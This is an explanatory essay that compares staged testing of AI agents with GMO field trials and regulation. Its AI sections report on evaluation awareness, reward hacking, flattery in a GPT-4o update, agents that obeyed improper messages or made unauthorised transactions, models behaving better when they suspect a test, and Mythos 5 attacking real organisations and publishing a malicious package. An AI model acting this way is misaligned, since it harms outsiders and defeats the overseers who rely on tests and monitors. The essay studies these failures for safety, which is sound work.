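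Scores on the same live benchmark also vary with the software around the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 22 combinations of model and software on Online-Mind2Web, and the best completed 42.3 per cent of tasks, well below Operator's earlier result. By July 2026, the highest score listed by Steel.dev, which sells browser software for agents, was 97.0 per cent, achieved by the commercial agent Browser Use Cloud.

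Agents still struggle on live websites. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live sites, such as buying something, booking an appointment or applying for a job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3 per cent of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 6.5 per cent. On 68 of the tasks, every model failed. By comparison, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, leads the results for Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, which uses copies of websites, with about 75 per cent.

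ClawBench tests agents on real sites but stops them before an order or form goes through. For each task, a person first completes the steps and identifies the final message that would place the order or submit the form. When the agent sends that message, a browser extension records and blocks it. Everything before that point happens on the real site, much as a crop in a field trial can grow outdoors but be kept from setting seed.

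The two live benchmarks differ mainly in what the tasks demand. Online-Mind2Web tasks mostly involve finding information, and Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong bot protection. ClawBench tasks require the agent to submit something, and the sites' defences often stop it. Some agents kept retrying at pages that block bots, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 120 tool calls on failed runs and 64 on successful ones. Others gave up early, with GPT-5.4 averaging only 13 tool calls per task.

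With six of the eight models, many failed runs reached the final confirmation and stopped there. ClawBench counts these runs as failures, as would a user who wanted groceries ordered. But a developer worried about agents spending money without permission might prefer that they stop at that point.

None of these figures isolates the effect of moving from a copy of a site to the original, because the tasks, models and grading change too. A proper comparison would give the same agent the same task on both, as the Zurich team did with its wheat. ClawBench's scores also depend on its setup. Each run starts with a fresh browser profile, which websites may be more likely to flag as suspicious than one used for years, and the automatic judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15 per cent of GPT-5.4's runs. The 33.3 per cent figure may be out of date, because TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* page now has a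 second set of 130 newer tasks and a live leaderboard.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Running a shop gives a rougher comparison, but one that involves real customers. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500, ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a daily fee, while a formula set how much customers bought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, and a person who tried the same task once finished with $844. Some runs failed badly because the agent misunderstood a delivery and never recovered.

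Anthropic and Andon Labs then let a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account, reports that the shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and gave discounts to staff who asked for them, even though staff made up nearly all its customers.

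The simulated customers could only buy or not buy, while the real ones argued, made odd requests and enjoyed seeing what they could get away with. The real customers were Anthropic employees, who may be unusually good at this, so an ordinary shop might have lost less money. The simulation and the shop also used different models, and one month in one shop is a very small sample.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credits some of this to procedure, such as making the agent look up prices and delivery times before it quoted them. Staff could still talk the agent into bad ideas. Andon Labs also made its simulation harder. In *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may try to overcharge, deliveries arrive late and customers ask for refunds. The insect studies suggested the same remedy of adding the missing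 factor to the closed test. In both cases, people knew what to add only after they had seen the failure outside the test.

### An update that passed its user trial

A limited trial with real people can miss a harm too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the offline tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it trusted the good results over the testers' impressions.

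This was a chatbot, but the same mistake could happen with an agent. The trial took place in the open with real users, yet it failed because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. A trial ten times larger would only have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much they liked it.

Deployment simulation might have caught the problem, because it would have produced thousands of flattering replies to ordinary messages, but a person or an automated audit would still have had to flag flattery as a fault. Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. That is encouraging, but it is a single case, tested after the behaviour was known.

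### Agents in groups

All of these tests involve one agent at a time, but companies increasingly let several agents work together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a set of agents can be unsafe even if each is safe alone. One agent may pass an error to another, or agents may agree with each other's mistakes instead of checking them.

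Agents built on the same model may also share its blind spots. Suppose two agents check every payment, and each misses one bad payment in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one bad payment in a hundred gets past both. If they always miss the same payments, one in ten still gets through. Testing either agent alone can't distinguish these cases, because each agent misses one bad payment in ten in both.

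OpenAI has begun to test how a single agent responds to messages that seem to come from others. It gave agents a browsing task in a sandbox with a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the instructions 52 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27 per cent of runs and never followed them.

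OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so the 52 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. The test also used messages fixed in advance, whereas real agents could answer one another. And OpenAI's measurements leave out agents that work side by side for the same user in Codex, although the company had noticed such agents communicating in its internal testing.

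A tester can look for group effects by putting several real agents in one sandbox. Reid and colleagues recommend moving groups of agents through stages that gradually increase their exposure to possible harm. Their advice covers only agents that a single organisation controls. On the open internet, agents from many companies may meet, and no single tester can assemble that group beforehand.

### Sorting the failures

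Failures of ability and failures of conduct need different tests, so it helps to separate them when sorting the misses by cause.

| Cause | Ability | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Missing factor | Sites that block bots | Flattery, which OpenAI had no release test for |
| Changed users | Shop customers who bargain | Less reliable forecasts from old public chats |
| Hidden state of real tools | Files and servers that a replay can't restore | Probably some of the misbehaviour that replays missed |
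| Interaction among agents | Errors passed from one agent to the next | Obeying improper messages from other agents |

Some cases fit more than one row. Bargaining customers were also a missing factor in the first simulated shop, and calculator hacking involves a browser tool, although the team mainly blames its own software for that miss. The causes still differ in how much a developer can do about them before release. Developers can replay an old model to measure how much error the test setup adds, and they can put several agents in a sandbox to see some of what they do together. Changed users are harder to test for, because people find new uses for a model only once they have it. A small release to real customers may be the only way to discover those uses.

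Failures of ability usually come to light sooner than failures of conduct. A user will find out if an agent doesn't book an appointment, but may see only a success if the agent books it using a password it had no permission to use. Better ability can also make bad conduct possible, since an agent that can't get past a website's login page can't spend anyone's money there. A rising score on ClawBench would therefore be good news about failures of ability, but also a reason to test conduct again.

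An agent's behaviour can also change with a few lines of instructions. In OpenAI's simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0 per cent of the relevant tests. When OpenAI gave it a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 7.4 per cent. OpenAI includes that policy by default for its users, so the lower rate is the better guide to its own product. A company that builds an agent on the same model without the policy should expect a rate closer to 38 per cent.

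## Agents that judge whether a situation is real

The wheat in the Zurich glasshouse responded to mildew, fertiliser and the lack of close neighbours, but it could not judge whether it was in a trial. If the team had copied the field's conditions exactly, the wheat would have grown under glass as it grew outdoors. An AI agent, however, may handle two tasks differently even when they match in everything that matters to the work, because one contains a clue that nobody real is involved, such as a customer with an obviously invented name.

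Whether a language model has beliefs in the full sense is an open question, and Anthropic's researchers have disagreed about it. A tester doesn't need to settle this, because a model can still classify situations as tests or real use, and its behaviour may depend on how it classifies them.

### Telling, saying and acting

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for three things that need separate measurements. A model may be able to tell a test from real use when someone asks. It may mention unprompted that it suspects a test, usually in its reasoning, the text it writes before it acts. It may also act differently because it suspects a test.

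Williams and colleagues measured the first two in their work on replaying ChatGPT conversations. They gave complete GPT-5.2 transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or real use. A separate monitor searched GPT-5.2's original reasoning for statements that it was being tested. The tests included checks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions, and reward hacking, in which it games the grading.

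| Source of transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% |

The fresh copy recognised between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the tests in each traditional group, including exam questions and coding benchmarks. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests seem to have come from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

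These figures show what GPT-5.2 could tell when given the whole transcript and asked directly, not whether it noticed during the test. In the reward-hacking tests, GPT-5.2 rarely mentioned being in a test in its reasoning, but it discussed grading or supervision in 76 per cent of runs. A monitor that looks only for explicit mentions of being in a test will therefore miss a lot of related thinking.

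A model can even get better at recognising tests while disclosing its suspicion less often. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. It disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent, so a tester who read only the disclosures would have thought the problem was shrinking.

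The same problem affects monitors, which are often AI models that read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, judging by pre-release tests.

In its system card (published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tries to measure the third thing, whether the model acts on the suspicion. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seems to have shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and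 32 per cent for Opus 5.

cheema objects that the card says little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in which direction or by how much. That is a serious gap. A model that checks a file twice because it suspects a test could get the same score as one that decides not to steal a password. Even the 43 per cent may be too low, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

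### Better behaviour under suspicion

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, a tester has to vary the suspicion while keeping the task the same. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes work of this kind at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

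In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line in the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent.

This result comes from a couple of days' work with one added line on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The added line may also have worked partly as a hint to behave. But another observation supports the same interpretation. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10 per cent of runs across all of peralice's traps, against about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, but it then cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that had exploitable flaws and wasn't built as a trap.

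A model can behave better in tests without planning to deceive anyone. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers found nothing malicious in the same tendency in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compares it to people behaving better when someone is watching. But if a model behaves better in tests for any reason, the tests will understate how badly it will behave elsewhere.

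This makes apparent progress between models hard to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether they would attack outsiders, as Mythos 5 had done in AISI's July incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of conduct rather than ability, in only 2 per cent of runs, but named it as a purpose of the exercise in 45 per cent when the team asked afterwards. The newer Claude models suspected an alignment evaluation much more often. The team couldn't tell whether Anthropic had trained these models to behave better or they had become better at spotting this sort of test.

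### Worse behaviour when nothing seems real

An agent can also think its surroundings are fake without suspecting a test of its conduct, as it reasonably might in a hacking exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore count the two suspicions separately. Suspecting a test of its conduct may make an agent look safer than it is, while thinking its targets are simulated may make it look more dangerous.

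The second kind of suspicion does harm when it's wrong. In July 2026, after its agents broke into real organisations, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the agents seemed to have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, revised that explanation, and the company conceded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

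The clearest sign of bias comes from an incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and they judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly drawn that conclusion for only about 1 per cent.

Anthropic then replayed the incident. The researchers cut the transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue while another model simulated its tools' responses. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, stronger signs that it was on the real internet raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without the stronger signs.

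If a sincere belief in the simulation had driven the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack rarer. The belief did have some effect, however. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity gives it a kind of momentum. This also limits what replays can show, because they begin after the model has started to misbehave.

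Other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. It touched the company's site in about two-thirds of replays, and adding a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A banner saying that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining contact was just reading pages or data. In the original run, an unreleased research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point. When the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the target was real, it stopped every time.

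Training may contribute to a model's tendency to assume its surroundings are fake. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so that assumption is usually right during training. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that nothing was real. Anthropic didn't find a single root cause, but an alternative version of Mythos 5 with more training on respecting limits reasoned with less bias.

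The AISI investigation found a similar gap between what an agent says and what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the notes that Mythos 5 was working from, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that its target was a real person outside the exercise. Once there were about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 out of 25. So a tester can't find out what an agent will do just by asking what it thinks of the plan.

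### A replication that really was a simulation

To test newer models, Anthropic built simulated hacking tasks that could not be solved within the rules. It counted severely harmful actions, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

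In every harmful run, the model treated something about the situation as fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after describing the environment as simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. Anthropic notes that the environment was a simulation, so these models were right, and it is cautious about what the results mean for the real world. The AI model running the test also adapted to each agent and tried to provoke misbehaviour, which probably made misbehaviour more frequent.

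A simple calculation shows what the replication leaves out. Suppose an agent does serious harm only when it takes its surroundings for fake, and is equally likely to do so whether or not it's right. Then:

*P*(harm in real use) = *P*(takes real surroundings for fake) × *P*(harm, if it takes them for fake)

Suppose an agent does harm 50 per cent of the time when it believes its surroundings are fake. If it recognises a sandbox as fake 80 per cent of the time, it will do harm in 40 per cent of sandbox runs. If it mistakes real surroundings for fake 1 per cent of the time in ordinary work, it will do harm in 0.5 per cent of cases. But when Anthropic replayed the research model's attempt to work out whether its internet was real, the model wrongly concluded 75 per cent of the time that the internet was simulated. At that error rate, the agent would do harm in 37.5 per cent of real cases, almost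 as often as in the sandbox.

The replication gives some idea of how an agent behaves when it thinks nothing is real. It can't show how often an agent will make that mistake on a real system, and Opus 4.7 did harm without making that mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, as long as nobody treats the 82 per cent figure as a forecast for ordinary use.

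### Can a test be realistic enough?

The obvious remedy, building tests that an agent can't tell from real use, conflicts with confinement for some tasks, because only real outsiders are perfectly realistic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs in AISI's test on the open internet. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

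Simulations can be convincing without real targets. Every website in the AISI study's 100 scenarios was simulated, but most of the models said the services were real more often than they said they were fake. In one run, Mythos 5 took a security certificate as proof that it had reached the real GitHub, a site where developers share code. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated the work of a research assistant inside an AI company, and the models they tested couldn't reliably tell the transcripts from real ones.

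A sandbox can become less convincing with each new model, though. In the AISI study, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so the team left Astra out of its re-creation of the July incident. Glasshouse trials don't have this problem, because a new wheat variety doesn't make the glasshouse less realistic.

More realistic sandboxes also don't help when a real situation looks like a test. A security company might use an agent to attack a practice network that is connected to live systems, and the agent would have good reason to think the live systems were fake too. The agent has to check which systems it is allowed to access, and stop if it can't find out.

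Replaying real traffic avoids part of the conflict, because the conversations have real openings and nobody receives the new replies. That is probably why the detector found GPT-5.2's simulated conversations no more suspicious than its real ones. The conflict remains for agents, because OpenAI simulates their tools for safety, and the simulated tools may have revealed to Astra that it was being tested. Replays also cover only situations that have already occurred. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules.

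Testers can also accept that agents will sometimes recognise a test, and measure how much this changes their behaviour. They would run the same task with and without a clue to whether it is a test, as peralice did, and report the difference, much as the Zurich team compared its wheat with and without mildew. If an agent behaves the same whatever it suspects, its suspicions do not distort the result.

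### What a clean result can still show

When an agent behaves well throughout a test, its stated reasons affect how reassuring the result is. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 delivered malicious code in any of the 100 hacking scenarios. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is more encouraging, but it also suspected it was being tested, which weakens the evidence.

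A clean result is the strongest evidence when the agent believed its targets were fake and still left them alone, because a real target would only give it more reason to hold back. Clean results from replayed conversations are also good evidence, at least for common kinds of misbehaviour, because the model has few clues about whether the conversation is real.

Good conduct from a fresh start is weaker evidence of what an agent will do once something has gone wrong. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage when it tested whether Claude models would undermine safety research. But when it placed the models in the middle of sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. In an account of earlier tests, UK AISI cautions that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

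More test runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they don't correct for an agent that suspects it is being tested. If an agent does no harm in 150 independent runs, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harm in that test is below 2 per cent. With 15,000 harmless runs, the limit falls to 0.02 per cent. If the agent recognised the test every time, neither limit applies to how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

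## How regulators decided that a GMO trial could grow

Someone has to decide whether the results from one stage justify the next, and regulators have been making that decision about GMOs for about forty years. Their procedures differ in what evidence a developer must supply, who judges it and what the developer may do afterwards. Very few procedures specify in advance what result would be good enough.

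### Familiarity, confinement and effects

In late 1988 a committee representing five American agencies asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, how to judge proposals to test modified organisms outdoors. The council's *Field Testing Genetically Modified Organisms* (1989) proposed a framework of three questions. Are we familiar with the organism and the place where it will go? Can we confine it? What would probably happen if the organism or its new trait lasted longer than intended, or spread?

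Reviewers of a plant trial first ask whether the plant, the trait and the site closely resemble earlier introductions that did negligible harm. If so, the trial can go ahead under ordinary plant-breeding practice. If not, the reviewers ask how well the grower can confine the plant. Where confinement is difficult or uncertain, they also consider what would happen if the plant escaped. A plant that could do serious damage might need a screened cage, while a less worrying one could be grown under looser confinement. Reviewers can relax the confinement as field results accumulate.

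Here, "familiar" means that reviewers know enough to judge whether the introduction is safe, so even a poisonous weed that botanists have studied for a century could count as familiar. The committee expected entire classes of plants to become familiar enough to need very little oversight.

The committee's confidence in small field trials came from experience with conventional breeding. *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the National Academies Press chapter on plants, estimates that a single maize or wheat breeder may plant 50,000 new genetic types a year. The committee could not document any plant that had escaped from an experimental plot of an acre or less and caused problems in a natural ecosystem. It suggested leaving low-risk trials, probably 95 per cent or more of all research, to local reviewers so that federal agencies could concentrate on the few where confinement was doubtful.

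The 1989 framework covered small trials, not commercial growing. The Oregon bentgrass was planted on 162 hectares (about 400 acres). The chapter gives a plant that pollinates freely near wild relatives as an example of one that is very hard to confine. Such a plant might need confinement as strict as that of a quarantine greenhouse. Bentgrass fits that description closely, so anyone who applied the framework to the Oregon fields would have had good grounds to object. But the framework was only advice, and it let reviewers decide case by case how much weight to give each question.

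### Three American routes outdoors

A developer who wants to plant a regulated crop in the United States applies to APHIS, the agency that authorises field trials. APHIS's *Movement of Certain Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2025) sets out the current rules, which offer three routes.

| Route | What the developer supplies | Time for APHIS to respond | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
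| Notification | Identity of the plant and its new genes, site, size, dates, and a promise to meet the standards | 30 days | A year of field testing, renewable |
| Permit | More detail, including the trial's design and plans to prevent escape and dispose of the plants | 120 days | A trial under conditions that APHIS sets |
| Petition for non-regulated status | A comparison with the unmodified plant, reports on all field trials, and any unfavourable information | 180 days | Freedom to plant and move the crop without a permit or notification |

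To use a notification, the developer must meet six conditions. For example, the plant can't be a weed in the area, the function of the inserted gene must be known, and the plant can't make a drug or an industrial compound. The trial must also meet the standards the developer promised, such as keeping the plant from persisting outdoors.

These standards set no isolation distance, maximum area or acceptable rate of crossing. The developer doesn't have to submit results from a glasshouse or a smaller trial, and a notification can cover a trial of any size. The developer must report on each trial within six months of its end, but renewal doesn't depend on the report. A developer could therefore plant a second, larger trial before APHIS had seen the results of the first.

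The largest step comes when a developer petitions APHIS to deregulate a plant. APHIS invites public comments for 60 days and then decides whether the plant is unlikely to pose a greater plant pest risk than its unmodified comparator. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) explains that APHIS must deregulate a plant if it finds that the plant isn't a pest, because its authority covers only plant pests. APHIS therefore deregulated bentgrass while it was blocking ditches. The petition rules don't specify how many sites or seasons of trials a developer needs.

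In August 2026, APHIS deregulated a chestnut engineered to tolerate the fungus that causes blight, having judged it no more likely than an unmodified chestnut to be a pest (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*). A chestnut can outlive any field trial by many decades, so APHIS had to rely partly on the comparison with ordinary chestnuts.

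Some modified plants need none of these routes. APHIS (2025) explains that the rules do not cover a plant that is unlikely to be a pest and contains no DNA from a pest. Two plants with the same new trait may therefore face different procedures because one contains a short stretch of DNA from a plant virus. This fits badly with the National Research Council's advice to judge a plant by its properties rather than by the method used to make it.

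### The 2020 rule and its annulment

In 2020 APHIS replaced these rules with ones that gave more weight to the plant's own properties. It exempted certain plants that conventional breeding could have produced. For the others, APHIS first looked for a plausible way the plant could become a pest, and required a permit only if it found one. According to the Congressional Research Service, reviews took about 41 days on average. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and gene-edited plants would now receive no oversight.

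Farming and environmental groups sued, and a federal court in California annulled the rule on 2 December 2024. The National Law Review reports that the court faulted APHIS for failing to analyse conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption for plants that conventional breeding could have produced. At least 99 plants had already received exemptions, and the court left those in place. It didn't need to find that any of the 99 was dangerous to annul the rule.

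The old procedures returned in stages, from permits in January 2025 to petitions in March, according to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. They may not last, since APHIS announced changes in July 2025 to how it reviews petitions. Mondaq's *APHIS Updates Practices for Reviewing Petitions Seeking a Determination of Nonregulated Status* reports that APHIS argued it was not obliged to keep assessing the environmental impact of petitions just because it had done so in the past.

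USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) went further and asked the public whether the rules should distinguish between engineered and conventional organisms at all. In June, APHIS sent an interim rule with new exemptions to the White House for review (Chemical Facility Security News, *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB*, 2026). Petitions have continued to arrive, including one that APHIS announced in November 2026 (Bergeson, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, 2026).

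### Steps in Europe, India and mosquito research

European law states the idea of staged release most directly. The preamble to the European Union's 2001 directive on GMOs adopts a "step by step" principle, under which developers should reduce containment and increase scale gradually, and only if evaluation of the earlier steps "indicates that the next step can be taken". The preamble also rules out marketing a GMO without satisfactory field testing in ecosystems it could affect, but doesn't say what makes a test satisfactory.

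The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) has separate procedures for research and market releases. For a research release, the developer applies to the national authority of the country where it wants to plant. For a market release, EFSA assesses the evidence, and the European Commission and the member states decide for the whole Union. Market consent lasts at most ten years before it needs renewal. The directive defines placing on the market as making a GMO available to third parties, even free of charge. The boundary between the two stages therefore depends on who receives the seed, and a developer who gives a few bags to neighbours has placed it on the market.

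India's 2008 guidelines limited the size of trials at each level. At Biosafety Research Level I, an applicant could plant at most one acre per site and 20 acres in total each season for each combination of crop and inserted DNA. Level II allowed up to 2.5 acres per site, and the regulator chose the number of sites case by case. A committee under the government's biotechnology department authorised Level I trials, while one under the environment ministry authorised Level II trials and advised on commercial growing. These limits restrict how much can escape at each level, but they don't specify what results a Level I trial must produce before Level II can begin.

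For modified mosquitoes, the World Health Organization published a guidance framework in 2014 and revised it in 2021. It has four phases:

1. Researchers study the mosquitoes in the laboratory, including in indoor cages that hold whole populations.
2. They test them outdoors under confinement, either in large cages or somewhere isolated, such as an island.
3. They release them openly in stages and measure the effect on wild mosquitoes and, eventually, on disease.
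4. Health authorities use them routinely and watch for problems.

Between phases, national authorities make a "go/no-go" decision based on safety, effectiveness, and regulatory and public acceptance. The WHO only advises. The sequence is harder to apply to a gene drive, a genetic element that an animal passes to far more than the usual half of its offspring. Some gene drives could spread from a handful of escaped mosquitoes, so a release planned as small may not remain so.

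### Naming the harm before testing for it

A regulator can judge a trial better if someone decides beforehand which results would count against the crop. Risk assessors call this problem formulation. They name a harm they want to prevent, trace each event that would have to happen for the crop to cause it, and only then choose what to measure.

For example, Bt maize pollen could reduce the number of monarch butterflies only if it lands on milkweed while caterpillars are feeding there, the caterpillars eat enough of it to die, and enough of them die to shrink the population. Researchers can start with whichever of these steps is easiest to check, because ruling out any one of them rules out this path to harm. Without identifying the steps first, they might record dozens of differences between two maize varieties and not know which ones matter.

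The method can't assess a harm nobody named or a path to harm nobody thought of. The Zurich team had no reason to trace a path from mildew resistance to ergot. Sometimes the law limits in advance which harms can be considered, as it did for bentgrass.

When a crop could cause harm by poisoning, as with many effects of Bt crops, regulators use tiers to decide how much testing is enough. The first tier is a high-exposure laboratory test. If it shows no effect on a species, testing of that species stops. If it shows an effect, testing continues under more realistic conditions, perhaps with plant tissue at a normal dose, then in outdoor cages and finally in an open field. Harm that persists in the open field counts heavily against approval.

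This approach saves effort, and the comparison of laboratory and field studies of Bt crops supported it fairly well. But a test can miss a real effect if it uses too few insects. Suppose 10 per cent of untreated insects die and the protein raises that to 20 per cent. With 30 insects in each group, the usual statistical test would miss the difference about four times in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 200 in each group. The high dose helps because it should make any real poisoning easier to see.

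These tests normally compare the modified plant with a similar plant that lacks the inserted gene. Koch and colleagues report that regulators also let developers reuse safety data from an earlier event if the new protein is nearly the same. In one case, the insecticidal proteins in two Monsanto maize events differed in 1 of their 653 amino acids. The two proteins had similar effects in feeding tests on two sensitive beetle species, so the earlier safety assessment could support approval of the newer event.

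Reusing the data seems reasonable when the proteins are that similar. A long series of such comparisons would be riskier, because small differences between successive events could add up to a large difference between the first and the last. American petitions reduce this risk by comparing each event with the unmodified plant, which doesn't change from one petition to the next. But the safeguard is incomplete, because the same rules also let APHIS extend an earlier decision to a similar plant.

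### Using trial results from another country

Many governments want field trials done on their own soil even when good data exist elsewhere. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues argued in 2014 that growing conditions matter more than borders. In their framework, a regulator can use foreign data if the trial measured something relevant to the local risk assessment and took place in a climate and farming conditions representative of those where the crop will be grown. They also advised developers to choose trial sites with this in mind. Public institutes and small companies would gain the most, because they often can't afford to repeat trials.

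This works best for traits that depend mainly on weather and soil, such as plant height or flowering time, and less well when the harm depends on local species. A site in Iowa might match the climate of a Mexican valley in every respect a trial needs, but it won't have the valley's teosinte, a wild relative that can cross with maize. The National Research Council made the same reservation about its own framework, which it wrote for the United States, because wild relatives differ from place to place.

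Problem formulation can help regulators decide which data from other countries they can use. If the path to harm runs through a wild relative of the crop, they need local evidence about that plant but may still accept foreign measurements of how much pollen the crop sheds.

### Judgement, precedent and numbers

Most of the numbers in these procedures limit how long an agency may take to answer or how much land a developer may plant. Hardly any specify a result that would keep a trial from growing, such as a maximum rate of crossing. The tenfold exposure in tiered tests comes closest, but it sets only the dose, and people still have to judge whether any effect is serious.

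There are good reasons not to rely on fixed numerical thresholds. A crossing rate of 1 per cent means little for a crop without wild relatives but could matter a lot for bentgrass, which has them. A precise limit can also be wrong. The rule for the Oregon bentgrass was set at 400 metres, but pollen travelled 21 kilometres.

Yet a decision based on judgement is hard for outsiders to check, and each approval makes the next similar one easier to grant. Regulators have often changed their criteria after something went wrong or began to worry them. After StarLink maize got into food, the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped approving insecticidal crops for animal feed alone, as GAO reports. Until August 2003, developers could use a notification rather than a permit to test plants that made industrial compounds. An interim rule then required a permit, and APHIS's *Introductions of Plants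 Genetically Engineered To Produce Industrial Compounds* (2005) confirmed that rule.

It would be better for the regulator and the developer to use their judgement before a trial begins. They could write down which result would prevent the next stage, with a numerical threshold suited to that crop and site. Problem formulation already supplies most of what they need. Setting the threshold in advance would stop anyone from choosing it after seeing the data, though it might still be wrong.

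### Do familiar crops need every step?

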